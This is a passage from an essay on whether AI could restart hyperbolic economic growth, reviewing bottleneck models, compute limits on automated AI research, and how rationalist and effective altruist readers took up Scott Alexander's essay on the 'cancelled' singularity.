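The case in which machines do everything assumes that nothing essential is left for people. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones questioned this in their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They accepted that AI which automates research could in principle produce a singularity. But if the economy needs many different tasks, the ones that are hardest to improve limit how fast it grows. Automating design, for example, doesn't speed up housebuilding if bricklaying takes as long as before. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that later work by Charles Jones, some of it with Christopher Tonetti, extends the point to the production of ideas, where "weak links" limit the gains from automating everything else.

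Erdil and Besiroglu reply that output could rise a great deal even if bottlenecks are permanent. They suppose that machines supply unlimited amounts of every automated task, while people move into the remaining tasks. How much output rises depends on the share of tasks left to people and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a lack of another and is low when bottlenecks are severe.

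| Share of tasks left to people | Rise in output, elasticity about 0.7 | Rise in output, elasticity about 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 128-fold | 8-fold |

An eightfold rise within eight years would mean growth of about 30 percent a year. But the supply of machine work is limited, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. Every figure in the table is also a one-off gain, because output stops rising at the new level until the tasks people still do are automated too. Such a gain answers the doubt that AI could speed up growth tenfold, but not the objection to a singularity.

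A 2026 model, also described in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, addresses that objection more directly. In this model, progress in one research field helps others, and a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research and finds that growth slows when the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

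AI systems that improve AI systems could form a much faster loop than one that runs through the whole economy, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that research is also limited by data and by computing power for experiments. Additional AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend more of their time waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise accepts that adding AI labour without adding equipment becomes less and less useful.

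Smarter models don't remove this limit by themselves. If each new model is more capable but needs as much compute to run as the last, a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed number of AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to a constant human population, which can't sustain exponential growth when ideas keep getting harder to find. Reducing the compute needed to run each model works like population growth, because the same chips can then support more AI researchers.

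Money can buy more chips, as Alexander had in mind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that once AI researchers are as capable as human ones, adding computing power could outweigh the growing difficulty of research, leaving it perhaps only a minor friction. The equations support this if machines can also build the chips, power stations and factories. If people still have to build them, the outcome depends on λ and β. The figure of 0.32 is for the whole American economy, and AI research may have a more favourable ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work the task of estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when feedback from the economy is included.

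Physical limits rule out infinite growth, as Alexander allowed when he wrote that growth would eventually hit some other bottleneck, but they don't rule out a long burst of it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even without any gain in efficiency, that leaves room for output to grow nearly a hundredfold, which would take less than 18 years at 30 percent a year. How fast people and machines can build is a tighter constraint. China, the precedent Erdil and Besiroglu cite, sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15.

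Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections. They gave five of them, including regulation, slow automation and scarce resources, a 10 to 33 percent chance each of blocking explosive growth, and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance each. If the objections were independent, the midpoints of these ranges would imply only about a one-in-four chance of explosive growth. They reach roughly even odds by arguing that the objections are correlated, since AI clever enough to get round one bottleneck could probably get round others. That is plausible, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on how much a large supply of intelligence can achieve, which they list among the open questions.

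### Evidence from AI in science

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that scientists who use AI in their work publish about three times as many papers as others and receive nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption is also associated with a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists, as work moves towards the areas with the most data.

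These figures are correlations, and scientists who were already productive may be quicker to take up AI. Paper counts also don't directly measure advances in technology, and the narrower range of topics could mean that some of the extra papers cover well-explored ground.

Even taken at face value, the gain is consistent with AI helping each researcher by a fixed amount, because people are still doing the research. Whether AI can let money buy research without limit depends on whether spending more on AI keeps producing more research when the number of human researchers stays the same.

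Forecasts for the world economy showed no renewed acceleration either. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1 percent in 2026. At that rate, output doubles in about 23 years, roughly the same doubling time as in the 1980s.

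## How rationalist and effective altruist readers took it up

The essay's main readers were rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities. Rationalists are interested in how to reason well, and gather on the forum LessWrong and on blogs such as Alexander's. Many of them were worried about AI long before it worked well. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of them, called longtermists, give great weight to people who will live far in the future. In *Book Review*, a post about Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, Aaronson describes a community that is disproportionately male and comfortably off, and whose members suffer real anguish if they feel forced to put their political values ahead of the truth.

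Both groups had a practical reason to care about ancient population figures. If growth could accelerate again within a lifetime, steering that acceleration might matter more than almost anything else a donor could fund. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had Roodman study the question for this reason.

### What was already in circulation

Hanson brought this history to a similar audience in June 1998, 21 years before Alexander did, by announcing it on the Extropians mailing list. The list was a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, was also active there. Hanson suggested that within about 50 years the economy's doubling time might fall to between one month and four years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) sets out the full argument.

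Hanson had also anticipated the essay's ending. His book *The Age of Em*, which Alexander had reviewed, imagines an economy staffed by computer emulations of human brains, so money buys workers as fast as factories can build computers. On Slate Star Codex, a commenter called MicaiahC was surprised that the essay didn't mention the book, and Algon33 joked that Alexander might be unknowingly plagiarising Hanson. Alexander answered with a link to Hanson's growth paper. His decision to leave out Christiano's rebuttal of it was honest, but it meant that newcomers to the subject saw the single curve without learning of a rival account.

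Christiano had already written his own blog post on hyperbolic growth. The research group AI Impacts also did the exercise that Alexander gives to his ancient forecasters. According to its *Historical economic growth trends*, someone extrapolating between about AD 1 and 500 would have predicted the singularity between 1700 and 2000. Someone doing so between 500 and 1000 would have predicted it for about 2100, and between 1300 and 1950, for the later 20th century. These predictions span four centuries, whereas Alexander's forecasters all agree. AI Impacts also found that growth had fallen behind the trend, but over the 20th century rather than in one particular year.

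In the AI Impacts model, an economy growing at 1 percent a year is about 200 years from infinity. For a curve of the kind Roodman later fitted, leaving out the shocks and the steady term,

years left = 1 / (*B* × growth rate)

so 200 years implies that *B* is 0.5, close to his estimate of 0.55. The agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but little about the past, since everyone working on the question drew on much the same few historical series.

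### The comment threads

The essay drew 255 responses on Slate Star Codex. The copy on LessWrong had 15 comments and a score of 108 about three years later. A site for systems thinkers reposted the essay's opening the day after it appeared, with a note expressing amazement at how many comments had arrived in a single day and a wish for more cybernetics on the blog. Von Foerster was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems.

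Much of the thread was off topic, with readers arguing about skyscrapers, sheep in the Scottish Highlands, and whether Thomas Aquinas should have commissioned a translation of Plato. Those who stayed on topic often spoke of the singularity being "cancelled" even when they disputed the 1960 date. Eric Rall, looking only at the British graph, thought it had been cancelled in the early 20th century and suspected that the First World War was the cause.

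A commenter called Anon searched the Slate Star Codex page for the economist Paul Romer and found no mention of him. Anon wrote that Alexander had "more or less reinvented endogenous growth theory", which explains new technology as the result of choices made within the economy. Romer had shared a Nobel prize for his work on the theory six months earlier.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives a small example of why the theory matters here. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose that over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment also quadruples, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling all four inputs multiplies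 output by nine, from 4 to 36. Growth speeds up because some of the output goes into research. Alexander touches on this route from money to ideas only briefly, in his remark about sending more people to college.

Two other readers defended von Foerster. Douglas Knight asked whether Anon meant that von Foerster had done the reinventing. Arabaga pointed out that endogenous growth theory began in 1962, two years after the doomsday paper, and so might have drawn on it. But the readers were arguing over who deserved credit for the theory of invention, which Alexander had added himself.

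The same thing happened on LessWrong, where a reader who had skimmed the 1960 paper could not see how von Foerster got from more people to faster technological growth. Nobody replied that von Foerster had not made that argument. One commenter answered by supposing that one person in a million is an irrepressible genius, and a later commenter stated that von Foerster's paper links productivity to population.

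Alexander introduced his first graph as possibly "the most depressing graph ever", but benwave, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, thanked God for it. Benwave thought a world that spends all its gains on making more people, and leaves them miserable, was a depressing joke, and that a world that spends them on more research programs sounded no better. The relief has a sound economic basis, since living standards rose permanently only once births stopped absorbing the gains. Another commenter, Eponymous, remarked that the essay had never shown a singularity to be desirable.

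One long argument started from the premise that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Nabil ad Dajjal rejected this premise and suggested that the contraceptive pill had cut births among the most intelligent people. The exchange turned into a dispute about IQ and heredity. The proposed effect would have come too late to explain the break around 1960. Nornagest answered that such selection would flatten the curve over generations, not within ten years, and Nabil ad Dajjal agreed that no effect could appear before the mid-1980s.

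### "Money into researchers"

The essay's line about converting money into researchers prompted readers to suggest other ways to do it. Terrail proposed a universal basic income, which would free people from pointless jobs to tinker and study. Eponymous preferred raising human intelligence, because humans at least have human values. Johan_larson argued that there was no shortage of researchers, because people with doctorates can't find research posts and investors turn away nearly every engineer with a plan. If so, money can already buy more researchers. That is probably true in any given year, but the supply of people able to do the work would eventually run out, and the essay is about the long run.

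Readers also questioned Alexander's distinction between AI that helps researchers by a fixed amount and AI that lets money buy research without limit. HALtheWise thought the distinction didn't matter, because research could become like farming, which still needs farmers even though the amount of food we produce no longer depends much on what one peasant could grow. The argument works only if the share of research that needs a human keeps shrinking, and the later models of bottlenecks depend on the same condition.

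Wolpertinger instead pointed to recent systems such as AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, and GPT-2, an early language model. These had come largely from making existing methods scale, Wolpertinger argued, so wealthy organisations could buy better results. The returns were less than proportional, but new techniques were improving them every few months. AI developed along those lines in the following years, and the comment has proved more accurate than most of the thread. The evidence still fell short of Alexander's condition, because improving a model is not the same as producing more research.

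Two commenters later became well known for work on the same questions. One, whose username matches Daniel Kokotajlo's, told another reader that AI Impacts was already collecting figures on book production before and after the printing press. The other, droodman, was almost certainly David Roodman, since a GitHub account with that name hosts the code for his *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

Roodman's report came out 14 months after the essay, but there is no sign that the essay prompted it. Roodman names Kremer and Hanson as influences and doesn't mention Alexander in the text.

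### From a cancelled singularity to "the most important century"

In LessWrong's annual review, readers judge which posts from at least a year earlier have lasting value. In the review of posts from 2019, one reader said that Alexander's essay had raised a hypothesis they had thought about more often than anything in his review of *Secular Cycles*, a book on the rise and fall of societies. Another valued it as an overview of growth and of "WTF happened in 1971", a popular internet meme about charts whose trends change around the year the dollar left the gold standard. The meme's date of 1971 happens to be closer than the essay's 1960 to when the growth trend changed.

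A third reader wrote a proper review, which placed the essay beside Christiano's post, Hanson's paper and Roodman's report. The reviewer wrote that the essay and Open Philanthropy's work together made a solid case that "the gods of straight lines" had thrown us into the most important century in history. This is a strange conclusion to draw from the essay, which is about a straight line that bent. The reviewer also thought that Roodman had reached similar conclusions to the essay's, among them that the Industrial Revolution was a very big deal. But Roodman and the essay disagree on that point, since Roodman's test counts against the view that the essay entertains.

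The clearest citation of the essay in later research on the subject comes from a critic, Garfinkel. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* uses it in much the same way, as an example of how longtermists treat the hyperbolic history as evidence that growth will speed up again. He also thanks Alexander, Christiano and Roodman for comments on a draft.

The comments under Garfinkel's post help explain why these readers cared so much about the shape of the curve: they wanted to know how suddenly AI would change the world. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In his comments there, he described how smooth growth could still look like a jump. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, nobody notices it in the totals while it is tiny. By the time it makes up a tenth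 of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. Even so, he thought a fast takeoff was unlikely.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, brought the idea to its widest effective altruist audience in a 2021 series of posts called "The Most Important Century". The series describes the same loop of people, ideas and output as the essay, but relies on Roodman for its case about past growth. In *a note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts that if the old data did not show acceleration, Roodman's projection would be undermined and someone would have to make a new one. His best guess is that a well-made replacement would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. At least three other posts in the series link to Garfinkel's critique.

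Karnofsky also challenged Alexander's default expectation of a boring future with 2 percent growth. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which discussed the series with him on its podcast, summarized his reply as saying that a boring future seems coherent only to people who haven't looked at it closely. Arithmetic supports him. At 2 percent a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century and 400-million-fold in a thousand years, so growth at that rate must end fairly soon by historical standards. But it could easily outlast this century, and it could end by slowing gradually.

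The podcast's summary of the past is simpler than Alexander's. Growth stayed below 0.1 percent a year for 99 percent of human history, and since about 1800 it has risen to more than 2 percent. Growth need not have been hyperbolic for this to be true, and Hanson's separate eras would fit this summary equally well. That makes the podcast's argument easier to defend than the essay's, but much less specific about what comes next.

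### Alexander's later writing on AI

When Alexander returned to AI forecasting on his next blog, Astral Codex Ten, he relied mostly on other evidence. In one 2022 post, he examined how Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, based on the computing power it would need. In another, he set out the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky over whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt.

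In 2025 Alexander joined Kokotajlo and three others in writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. It resembles the ending of Alexander's essay, but its feedback loop runs mainly inside an AI company and takes months, while the historical loop ran through harvests and births and took centuries. The forecasts behind the scenario start from recent trends in computing power and AI ability, so they would not need to change even if every population estimate before 1500 were wrong by a factor of two.

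An AI-generated abstract of the Slate Star Codex essay, in the online bibliography of the effective altruist writer Pablo Stafforini, keeps the idea that AI could "convert money into researchers" but loses some of the reasoning around it. The abstract credits von Foerster with tying technology to population. It also says that AI would continue the cycle of technological advance and population growth, whereas Alexander argued that AI could restart the cycle without population growth. It says that AI "may" revive hyperbolic growth, but makes this claim without Alexander's warning that this part of the essay was especially speculative.

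The doomsday date drew attention independently of Alexander's essay. Time reported it in 1960, and Shendruk, Gibbs and Rocha focused on von Foerster's own paper when they wrote about it in 2026.
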